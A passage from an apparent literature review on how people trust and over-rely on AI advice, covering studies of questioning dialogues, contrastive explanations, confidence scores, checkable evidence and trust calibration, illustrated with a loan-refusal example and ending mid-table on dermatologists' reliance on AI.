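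Participants who had answered questions were most likely to miss an error on a subject the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of the answers that broke a requirement on one of those subjects, but only 43% of those with an error elsewhere. If the assistant had asked who would install the lock, people seemed to treat the installation as settled and overlooked that it would take two weeks. The paragraph with the error also followed the preference they had just stated, so it may have seemed more carefully considered. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

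Participants who had answered the questions felt that the assistant understood their needs better and saw less need to double-check its answers. The two groups' ratings of its general trustworthiness did not differ significantly. As with the language-model group in the loan experiment, a trust questionnaire would not have shown that the participants who had answered questions were accepting more errors.

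An assistant that asks its user questions can therefore make overreliance worse. Asking the loan applicant how much she wants to repay each month may be useful, but it could also make her less likely to notice that the loan on offer costs more than the limit she gave. Zheng and colleagues suggest that, after giving its answer, the assistant also ask the user to compare that answer with their requirements. They have not tested whether this works.

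### Whether the skill lasts

If questioning makes people better at reasoning, they should also make better decisions when the system is switched off. Explanations don't automatically have this effect. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Gajos and Mamykina in which AI recommendations with explanations did not improve people's own decisions, even though the explanations contained facts people could have learned from. They also cite a case from accounting in which a firm stopped using a software system after many years and found that its staff's skills had declined.

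In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for a month. Every two weeks, participants judged whether news headlines and their accompanying pictures were real or fake. In each of the three sessions, they judged four items alone, then discussed the same items with a chatbot and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

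The discussions raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. This is not evidence of better judgement, because the researchers had already removed every item the AI got wrong, so participants could improve simply by agreeing with it. They changed their minds in 81% of the conversations they began with a wrong answer.

Participants' accuracy without help on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in the last week than in the first. The decline came almost entirely from fake items that people took for real. At the start of each session, before people had talked to the AI, accuracy fell by 6.8 points over the same period, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants may therefore have been tired or still leaning on the AI right after the conversation, and recovered by the next session. The study had no comparison group that did the same task without ever using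 the AI, so how much of the decline the AI caused is unknown.

The chatbot in this study was the opposite of Socratic. Rani and colleagues had instructed it to persuade participants of the correct answer with facts from a web search. Still, it sometimes asked questions, and the researchers looked for links between its style and people's accuracy on fake items:

- Guiding questions went with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18, which could be chance) but higher accuracy on new items afterward (0.29).
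- Questions about how confident people were went with lower accuracy afterward (−0.42).
- When the chatbot played devil's advocate, accuracy during the conversation was much lower (−0.56), but this happened in only 6 of the 48 cases analysed.

This fits the idea that guiding questions take effort at first and help later. The evidence is weak because the researchers examined 21 kinds of conversational move, and the link between guiding questions and later accuracy only just reached significance (p = 0.047). The chatbot may also have asked more guiding questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes. The result for confidence also suggests that questions differ in their effects, and that some may only make people doubt themselves.

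Buçinca and colleagues did find an improvement in people's own skill. They asked 628 people, most without special knowledge, to choose the best exercise for fictional characters. One was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old woman who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation listed all the reasons for the AI's choice, pilates. A contrastive explanation began with what many people would choose, in this case resistance training. It acknowledged that this builds more muscle, then explained that pilates does more for flexibility.

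To write such an explanation, the system needs a second model that predicts what a typical person would answer. Software compares that answer with the AI's choice and selects only the points on which they differ. A language model then puts those points into words. The loan officer might read: "Many people would approve this loan because of the applicant's salary, but the system refuses it because the repayments would take up half of that salary."

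People who received contrastive explanations improved their own decision-making significantly more than people who received ordinary ones, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. People seemed to learn less when the system picked the alternative at random instead of predicting it, though this difference was only marginally significant. The explanation may therefore work best when it addresses a mistake the person was likely to make.

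This is mixed evidence for questioning users. People learned when the dialogue engaged with their own reasoning, as supporters of questioning expect. But the system guessed their answers without asking them anything, and people who had to state their answer first did not learn significantly more. The benefit of committing to an answer may come mostly from comparing it with another one, and a well-designed explanation can offer that comparison with less effort and annoyance for the user.

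The two studies of skill differ in too many ways to show that the style of the dialogue explains their results. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study learned to match exercises to a few stated goals, which have a fairly simple logic. Those in Rani and colleagues' study had to recognise fakes on subjects from elections to disasters, and what they learned about one picture may not have helped with the next. Buçinca and colleagues also measured learning only over the short term, so the skill their participants gained might have faded within the month that Rani and colleagues covered.

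## The case for judging by track record, stated confidence and checkable evidence

The dialogues described so far require lay people to think about the reasons for a decision, whether the AI answers questions or asks them. Some researchers believe this is often too difficult. Patients can rarely assess a surgeon's reasoning, but they can find out how many of her operations succeed and get a second scan. Similarly, the loan officer could check how often the system is right, how much confidence it reports in this decision, and whether the missed payment it cites is in the bank's records, without assessing why it refused the applicant.

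### What lay people make of reasons

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) present *EUCA*, a framework that helps designers build explanations of AI for people with no technical knowledge of it. They interviewed 32 such people in and around Vancouver about everyday uses of AI, such as estimating the price of a house or the risk of diabetes. Participants sorted cards showing twelve kinds of information about the AI. Most cards described its reasoning, but one gave its overall accuracy and another its certainty about a single prediction.

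Participants found some of the explanations easy to read but drew the wrong conclusions from them. All of them immediately understood a chart of feature importance, but some assumed the most important features caused the outcome. One saw that body weight ranked above exercise and planned to change their diet instead of going to the gym. Only a few correctly read a chart of how two features interact, and some thought the model's decision rules were instructions people had given it.

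One participant said that the accuracy figure was "like using my brain", while the case of a similar person with diabetes "kind of got me in the gut". A single similar case is much weaker evidence than an accuracy figure, but it made this participant trust the AI on an emotional level. Another participant wanted to see how the AI had classified similar birds because it was only 85% accurate.

The interviews show how people react to paper mock-ups. Jin and colleagues did not test whether any of the cards helped people tell a correct prediction from a wrong one.

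### Accuracy figures and labels

An accuracy figure is the same for every file, so an officer can use it to judge how far to trust the system in general, but not to identify which refusals are wrong. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, cite Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, where the AI was far more accurate than people alone. Showing people its accuracy made them accept more of its verdicts, whether right or wrong.

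Labels go further by sparing people the figures. *The Care Label Concept* (Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues, 2021) proposes them for people who don't want to spend time understanding a model. People could read the labels at a glance, like the washing instructions in a shirt, and use them to compare models. Software first tests whether a model meets its stated guarantees, so lay people rely on that test instead of examining the model themselves.

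Morik and colleagues tried out the testing software, but their trial doesn't show whether people who see a label trust the right systems. A label could help a bank choose between two products, but it would do little for the refused applicant, because the system would carry the same label whether it was right or wrong about her.

### Confidence in a single decision

A confidence score, unlike an accuracy figure, changes from case to case. Zhang and colleagues had 72 online workers predict people's income group, as in the experiment by Mindlin and colleagues. Participants practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more. For each case, they gave their own answer and then chose between it and the model's. Half the participants also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these numbers closely matched the model's actual accuracy.

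Without confidence scores, people switched to the model's answer about equally often whether it was almost certain or close to guessing. With the scores, they switched much more often when its confidence was above 80%, as supporters of confidence scores would hope. The pattern held even for participants who had to decide whether to leave the case to the model without seeing its prediction.

Yet people's final decisions were no more accurate. People alone were right 65% of the time, and the model 75%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for both. When the model's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so trusting it more changed little. When its confidence was low, their own answers were even less accurate than its predictions.

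When there are only two possible answers, a model that is 55% sure is still the better guess unless the person can be right more than 55% of the time alone. A low confidence score is more useful to someone who can find out more, such as a loan officer who can ask for rent records or pass the file to a senior colleague. Participants in the experiment could not do this. Some knew one detail that the model lacked, marital status, but this made no significant difference. The model was almost as accurate without it, so knowing it probably helped little.

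In a second experiment, nine people saw a feature importance chart instead of a confidence score. The researchers thought that a chart showing no strong reasons might warn people that the model was unsure. The chart had no noticeable effect, and people switched about equally often at every level of the model's confidence. But each of the three groups compared had only nine people, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

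### How well a model's confidence separates right from wrong

The scores that Zhang and colleagues showed people were accurate on average, but such scores can still be poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) collected results from studies that used a language model's confidence to tell correct answers to factual questions from wrong ones. The AUC values were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, and User B in the earlier example had an AUC of 0.76. A person who relies only on the model's confidence cannot separate correct answers from wrong ones better than that confidence does.

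Yona and colleagues used a simulation to ask what would happen if a model that gets 25% of questions wrong withheld its least confident answers until the error rate fell to 5%.

| AUC of the model's confidence | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or more | less than 5% |

If the model with an AUC of 0.71 were asked 1,000 questions, it would withhold 390 of its 750 correct answers. If the 5% refers to all the questions asked, people would see 360 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, an error rate of about one in eight.

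Some of the AUC values come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old, and newer models may do better. However, Yona and colleagues conjecture that models have improved mainly because they encode more facts, not because they are better at detecting when they lack the answer. The figures also come from language models answering factual questions without looking anything up, so a bank would have to measure how well its own system's confidence separates right from wrong decisions.

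A model can express doubt about an answer instead of withholding it. Yona and colleagues want the model's wording to match how likely it is to give the same answer if asked again. Steyvers and colleagues found that wording explanations to match a model's confidence brought people's confidence in its answers closer to its accuracy. But a model can repeat the same mistake every time, so its stated confidence shows the officer that it is consistent, not that it is right.

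### What confident errors do to trust

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied how people react when a confidence score they have learned to use misleads them. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the outcome. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

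For the control group, the confidence score was a good guide throughout. The AI was right about 70% of the time, with a confidence of 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong. Another group saw ten such answers, then five wrong answers with a confidence of at least 70%, then 45 more like the first ten. This group bet an average of 5 cents and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group. Showing five correct answers with low confidence instead had a smaller negative effect.

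The researchers also varied the number of confidently wrong answers. Participants could regain money and confidence over the many ordinary answers that followed, but most groups had not caught up by the end.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Winnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 207 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 188 cents |
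| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 193 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 158 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 147 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 118 cents |

A single confidently wrong answer had no significant effect on bets. After five or more such answers, people's judgements became more accurate again towards the end, but their bets stayed low. Bets measure trust only indirectly. Participants could bet that the AI was wrong, so a small bet shows doubt about their own judgement as well as about the AI.

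Their caution was reasonable, since a third of the first 15 answers had been confidently wrong and they had no sign that this had stopped. The simulated AI's normal confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones far better than real language models' scores do, with an AUC that works out at about 0.96. People who use a real model will see confident errors from the start, and may never rely on its confidence as much as these participants did.

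### Evidence that people can check

The officer can use stated confidence to judge how far to trust a decision, but evidence could let him check it. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), *Show me the evidence*, 208 people saw a language model's verdicts on eight claims, one of which was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. They saw how certain the model was, and two of the three groups got a written explanation. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page.

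Participants accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.0, compared with about 0.2 for the group without explanations in the loan experiment. The written explanations made no significant difference to how much advice people accepted.

These figures don't show how much the documents helped, because every group had them. Comparing the two experiments is also risky, because a document can settle a claim about windmills but not whether an applicant will repay a loan. Participants could also ask for more research instead of committing to an answer. Even with that option and the evidence one click away, they accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts.

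Participants did use the evidence. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In early trial runs, participants had to decide whether the claims were true, with no time limit, and they often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. People who can read and understand the evidence may not need the AI's verdict. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI.

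People can also rely on an explanation instead of checking the evidence. Of those given no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that were given one. People who trusted the AI more said they used the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29), so those more likely to accept a wrong verdict may also be less likely to check it.

Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources so that people couldn't judge them by reputation. Some participants then looked for other signs of reliability and trusted documents with statistics more. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources, even though they clicked on one only 22% to 28% of the time. The names of reputable sources may have been enough to influence them. If so, people could be misled when a language model cites a source that doesn't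 exist or doesn't support its answer.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, often without being aware of it. A simple way to write this is that checking pays when

$$p \times q \times L > C$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the advice is wrong, $q$ is the chance that a check would reveal the error, $L$ is the loss from following wrong advice, and $C$ is the cost of checking.

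Suppose the bank's system is wrong 15% of the time, a wrong refusal costs the bank £400, and a check finds half of the errors. A check is then worth up to 0.15 × 0.5 × £400 = £30 to the bank. If the system were wrong only 1% of the time, a check would be worth £2, and the officer might sensibly leave most refusals unchecked. But if a wrong refusal would cost the applicant £4,000, the same check is worth £300 to her when the error rate is 15%.

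Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the way out of a maze. The maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people could easily solve themselves, showing the route did not change how often they accepted wrong suggestions. There was no clear difference in 25 by 25 mazes either. In 50 by 50 mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw only the suggested exit, since following a line took much less effort than solving the maze. A written list of directions was hard to follow and worked no better than the suggestion alone.

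The researchers also made errors easier to see by colouring the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in this group accepted a wrong suggestion. In another study, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

These results are good evidence that people can overcome overreliance when checking is easy or the reward is high. Other explanations may have failed because they took too much effort to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that, in a task such as reading comprehension, checking the AI's argument can take as much effort as answering the question.

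But a route through a maze is an unusually good explanation, because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall, and a route that reaches the exit without crossing one proves the answer right. The explanation of a loan refusal can't be checked this way, because a short credit history can count heavily in both correct and wrong refusals. In the formula, $q$ is close to zero, so even a shorter or clearer explanation would not be worth checking. The bank's system also can't mark errors that it can't detect.

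The officer can still check the facts behind the refusal. If the system counted a missed payment, he can open the account record, and the applicant can compare it with her bank statement. This would reveal a recording error, but not whether the system gives missed payments too much weight.

### Whose record it is

An accuracy figure describes the cases on which it was measured. Suppose the bank's system is right about 90% of salaried applicants and 65% of the self-employed. If four in five applicants are salaried, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 65% = 85%. A self-employed applicant who sees the 85% figure will trust the system too much, even though the figure is correct.

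One participant in the interviews by Jin and colleagues wanted to see a typical case from the data behind a diabetes prediction, and would have been suspicious if it described a man whose details were very different from their own. It is sensible to ask whether a model works for people like oneself, but a typical case is poor evidence of this, because a model can work well for people who are rare in its data or badly for people who are common. A separate error rate for each group would be more informative, provided that the groups are large enough.

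For loans, the track record is also incomplete. An accuracy figure based on repayments covers only approvals, but a refused applicant most needs to know how accurate the refusals are. The bank can estimate that only by making further assumptions or by lending to some of the people the system would refuse.

### What a dialogue could add

People can judge a decision by track record, stated confidence and checkable evidence only if they see them, and they may not think to ask. The menu in the loan experiment had no question about errors. Without being asked, a dialogue system could show the error rate for similar applicants and display the account record next to the refusal.

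*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of what makes people check an AI's answers. General warnings that the AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. More specific information looked more promising, though the evidence is limited. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people find errors and rely on it more appropriately in three tasks. With this approach, when the officer opens a self-employed applicant's file, he would be told that the system often misjudges such applicants.

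The review also describes a Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The tribunal held the airline responsible. A customer who has just received a clear answer has little reason to search for another one. A link to the right page beside the chatbot's answer would at least have made it easier to check.

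The order in which the dialogue presents information may also matter. Blanchard and colleagues report that when an AI explained its answers, people rated the answers more highly, asked fewer follow-up questions and relied more on the wrong answers. An officer who first reads a fluent reason for the refusal may never ask how often such refusals are wrong. Showing him the error rate and the account record before the reason might prevent this, but researchers would need to test it.

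## Whether trust follows actual reliability

Telling the loan officer how often the system errs helps only if his trust changes to match. All four positions depend on assumptions about what changes his trust. People who want the officer to question the AI expect his trust to follow the quality of its answers, while critics expect it to follow how convincing the answers sound. Researchers who want the system to question him assume his trust is often too high until something interrupts it. Those who favour track records assume he will use the record once he has seen it.

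### Trust in a whole system

People notice large differences in accuracy. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared programs that were right about 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, with explanations that were more or less faithful to how the program worked. A more accurate program was always trusted at least as much as a less accurate one, whichever explanations they gave, so accuracy mattered more than faithful explanations. But anyone would notice a program that is wrong 97% of the time, and the bank is more likely to be choosing between systems that are right 85% and 90% of the time.

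A stated accuracy figure can mislead people even when it is true. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) describes a task in which people tried to spot deception with an AI's help. Telling them that the AI was right 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss, made them trust it more than giving no figure did. Trust rose with the stated figure, but a bank could apparently raise trust in a useless system just by publishing its accuracy. Explaining the 50% figure as a frequency removed almost all of the increase in trust it had caused.

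*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled studies, including one by Rechkemmer and Yin, in which the accuracy people observed often affected their trust and reliance more than the accuracy the researchers stated. If the same holds for the officer, his own experience with the system could outweigh what the bank tells him about it.

But people can observe accuracy only if they find out which answers were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people took advice from language models that varied in helpfulness. Unless participants learned the correct answers, how much they relied on a model did not vary significantly with its ability. Learning that a model was consistently unhelpful reduced their reliance, but it fell to around chance level only when they had also been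 very confident in their own answer beforehand. The pattern was the same for fixed hints and open-ended advice. The loan officer seldom gets such feedback, so his situation is close to that of the participants who never learned the answers.

Giving a system feedback can also change people's trust in it, regardless of how accurate it is. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants who corrected a system that detected things in images trusted it significantly less than participants who only watched, perhaps because correcting mistakes draws attention to them. Whether the system's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same had no significant effect on trust. Participants who saw it rise were more likely than those who saw no change to agree that the system was updating correctly, so they seem to have noticed the improvement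 without trusting the system more.

### Five ways to introduce a skin cancer detector

Ventura and colleagues tested whether the right introduction to a system can bring lay people's trust closer to its reliability. They recruited 418 people in the UK, balanced by sex, age and region, and taught them a simple rule for recognising skin cancer. Each participant then judged 15 predictions about whether a mole was a melanoma, a dangerous form of skin cancer.

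For each mole, participants saw the image, a score for how likely melanoma was, a score for how familiar this kind of image was to the system, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. They rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy, each from 0 to 100. The 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best won a bonus, so they had no reason to inflate their ratings.

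The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five introductions. The figures below are average ratings for the individual predictions, combining trust and trustworthiness.

| Introduction | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Least information, no examples | 67 |
| Two examples of confident predictions | 70 |
| Two examples of unconfident predictions | 71 |
| One example of each | 71 |
| One of each, plus a warning about the system's limitations | 73 |

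The warning explained that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a great deal, even though the mole was the same. The people who read it gave the highest trust ratings, although such a warning might be expected to lower trust. The only significant difference in the table is between this group and the group with the least information. It remained, at about 6 points, after the researchers adjusted for people's knowledge and general inclination to trust technology.

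Ventura and colleagues also measured how far each person's ratings were from six benchmarks, such as the system's accuracy and the share of melanomas it caught. They conclude that only disclosing limitations reliably affected calibration, and only in the ratings of individual predictions. This conclusion is generous, because the group told about the limitations differed significantly in this distance from the group given the least information on only three of the six benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy.

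The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the warning, because the warned group had seen two examples that the other group had not. In a fairer comparison, with people who saw the same kinds of example but no warning, the warned group's trust was only 2 points higher, a difference well within chance (p = 0.42). People may have found the system more trustworthy the more the researchers told them about it.

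In each of the five groups, average trust did not differ significantly from the accuracy of the predictions people saw. Ventura and colleagues suspect that this match may be a coincidence rather than good calibration. Someone who puts the slider near 70 for most predictions, like User A in the earlier example, will look well calibrated whenever the system is right about 70% of the time.

### What fifteen cases can teach

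The 15 cases came in five sets, some with more errors than others. The set people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far their trust was from the benchmarks, while the introduction explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were.

The set of cases explained 31% of the differences in calibration partly because of how calibration is measured. If everybody reported 70% trust whatever they saw, people whose system was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, and people whose system was right 50% of the time would be 20 points off. The set would then explain all the differences in calibration, even though nobody had adjusted their trust to the system's reliability. The trust ratings themselves are a better measure of whether people did so, and the set explained only 6.4% of the differences in those. It explained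 0.2% of the differences in answers to a final questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole.

Participants' general inclination to trust automated systems was much more strongly related to their questionnaire scores. Those who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of this inclination rated the system about 9 points higher out of 100. An officer's trust in the bank's system may therefore depend more on the officer's general inclination to trust such systems than on the system itself.

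The researchers had also expected calibration to improve over the 15 cases and found no evidence that it did. This is weak evidence against improvement, because they could not model calibration over time reliably and had only the trust ratings to go on. Those ratings fell by about 3 points from the first case to the last, and the decline was no longer significant once the researchers took the introductions into account. More importantly, participants never learned which predictions were right, so they could learn what the screen usually looked like but not how often the system was wrong. The study therefore gives little evidence about what people could learn from cases with known outcomes.

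Participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy were strongly correlated, at between 0.87 and 0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Researchers distinguish these three ideas, but lay people may treat them as one. Alternatively, participants may have got tired of giving three ratings for every mole and repeated the same answer.

### Trust in a single answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge individual answers from a language model. The model answered exam questions on subjects such as physics and history, or short trivia questions, and explained each answer. For each of 40 answers, participants read the question and the explanation and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

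The researchers estimated the models' confidence in their answers but never showed these estimates to participants. For the exam questions, they used the probability that the model assigned to the option it chose. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". They could then compare both people's confidence and the model's confidence with whether the same answers were correct.

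In the first experiment, 122 people saw the explanations the models normally produce. The table also shows results from a second experiment with 179 people, in which the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's own confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| ECE, people with normal explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
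| ECE, people with matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUC, model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC, people with normal explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC, people with matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With normal explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones. The models' own confidence was a much better guide, so the models had information about their likely mistakes that was missing from their explanations.

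With GPT-4o mini, people's calibration was almost as good as the model's, but they were no better at spotting wrong answers than people were with the other two models.

On the exam questions, people mostly erred by being too confident. The choice of questions may have exaggerated this. The researchers wanted a similar number of questions at every level of the model's confidence, so they included more hard ones than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a large sample of trivia questions right but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who knew how accurate the model usually is would have seemed overconfident. But this doesn't explain the low AUC.

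People who considered themselves knowledgeable were not clearly better judges. With GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half the questions on a subject right had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest.

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), by contrast, people trusted an AI's correct predictions significantly more than its wrong ones. But a statistically significant difference may still be small, and participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues could also tell when the AI was right, but only slightly better than chance. The refused applicant needs the officer to tell right decisions from wrong ones well enough to find her file.

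### Longer explanations and honest wording

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied whether the model's explanations described it as sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, and whether they were long, short or without reasons. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A statement without reasons, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", had about nine words.

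People were more confident in answers with explanations of about a hundred words than in answers stated in one short sentence, but they were no better at spotting errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the short statements, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference. These values are lower than in the first experiment because the model expressed the same three levels of confidence about every question, regardless of its actual confidence.

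To see what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, the researchers then looked only at the ratings where it did. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match up to a confidence of 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. In these ratings, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as the table shows. With GPT-4o mini, they were better calibrated than the model itself.

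This was a simulation, so no participant used an assistant whose wording was consistently honest. People who did might learn to pay more attention to the wording. The researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. The AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 instead of 0.69 when averaged over all possible cut-off points, still better than the 0.59 with normal explanations. Another experiment, with 81 people and wording produced in a different way, gave similar results.

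Asking a model to sound unsure can also change what it claims. On one question, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together then have the same velocity. When the researchers asked for a very short explanation of why it was not sure, it ended by naming a wrong option as correct. An assistant that hedges its correct answers in this way could lead people to reject them.

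On the exam questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and overall they were right about as often as the model. With GPT-3.5, participants were right 51% of the time and the model 52%. With PaLM 2, participants were right 45% of the time and the model 47%. On the questions where participants chose a different answer, the model was right less often than usual, at 39%, but participants were right only 33% of the time.

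Honest wording did not improve people's own answers either. They could see more clearly which answers to doubt, but had no better ones to replace them with. Zhang and colleagues found the same with confidence scores. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) adds, in a summary of such research, that people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones when both have the same confidence score.

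### Newer models and follow-up questions

GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini are now old. A more accurate model would narrow the calibration gap even if people's trust stayed the same, but it would not by itself help anyone find the remaining errors.

Better writing might make the remaining errors harder to find. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* also cites a study in which people saw one explanation at a time. They rated answers as equally trustworthy whether the explanations were genuine or misrepresented the model's reasoning. An officer who sees only one explanation for a refusal is in the same position.

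Neither Ventura and colleagues nor Steyvers and colleagues let participants ask questions. A supporter of dialogue could argue that a single question might have exposed a weak explanation. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, studied what people do when they can ask questions. Seventy-seven people used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to rank items by their importance for survival, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and checked how many ended up in people's work.

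In Liu and colleagues' study, people who passed on more of the chatbot's errors sometimes hesitated over an answer and asked a follow-up question, but then accepted the answer anyway. People who passed on fewer errors had read the task carefully at the start and worked more independently after checking what the chatbot wrote. This fits the view that asking a question can ease people's doubts without establishing whether the answer is right. But the researchers observed these habits rather than assigning them, so being careful may explain both how people asked questions and how many errors they caught. The time limits also made it hard to finish without the chatbot.

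### What people say and what they do

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin, Gajos and Glassman (2020) found that asking which kind of explanation people trust most, as researchers often do, can lead to the wrong design. Participants looked at photos of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave its own answer, which was right 75% of the time.

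Sixty-five participants saw two kinds of explanation, each for half of the meals. One showed four photos of meals the AI had classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Participants said afterwards which version of the AI they trusted more. The last two columns give the measures from signal detection theory, calculated from the average results.

| Explanation | Trusted it more | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | Threshold c |
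|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar meals | 35% | 78% | 37% | 1.10 | −0.22 |
| Ingredients | 65% | 81% | 52% | 0.83 | −0.46 |

Most people trusted the list of ingredients more than the examples of similar meals, even though the list left them worse at spotting errors. They also found the list more helpful and preferred it overall. They accepted more than half of the wrong advice when they saw the list, compared with 37% when they saw similar meals. Their acceptance of correct advice did not differ significantly between the two.

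The photos probably made errors easier to see. When the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, the pictures of fries beside the churros revealed the mistake. A list of ingredients takes more thought to check. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people avoided this effort by following the AI, and may even have taken the harder explanation as a sign that the AI was competent.

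Explanations helped overall. People who saw them were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 46% for people without AI. The people who saw explanations also reported more trust. So stated trust and good decisions can rise together, but using trust to choose between the two explanations would still have been a mistake.

Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different task. They told 183 other people how much fat each meal contained and asked them to predict what the AI would decide. This time most people put more trust in the explanation that showed similar meals, and they predicted the AI's decisions equally well with both explanations. People therefore trusted a different explanation more in the second task, and there was no sign that either one was better for catching errors.

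In the income experiment by Mindlin and colleagues, people who had a dialogue were better at predicting the model's output. This supports letting people ask questions, but the benefit may not carry over to real decisions. People have to study a model's explanations to predict its output, whereas a loan officer making a decision can ignore them.

Trust can also fall without any visible change in behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that shows the evidence for individual claims in a language model's answers about scholarly literature. Twenty-six people used both this interface and an ordinary one. They reported less trust in the model when they could see the evidence, a medium-sized difference, but did not rely on it significantly less. A designer who asked only about trust would have concluded that the interface made people more careful. However, with so few participants,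 the study could have missed a modest change in reliance.

### Doctors who rarely change their minds

Experts also show a gap between trust and reliability. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists, who averaged 15 years of experience, to each classify 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant. The dermatologists gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and could then change their mind.

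| | Cases | Switched to the AI's answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor first wrong, AI right | 1,384 | 139 | 10.0% |
| Doctor first right, AI wrong | 569 | 82 | 14.4% |

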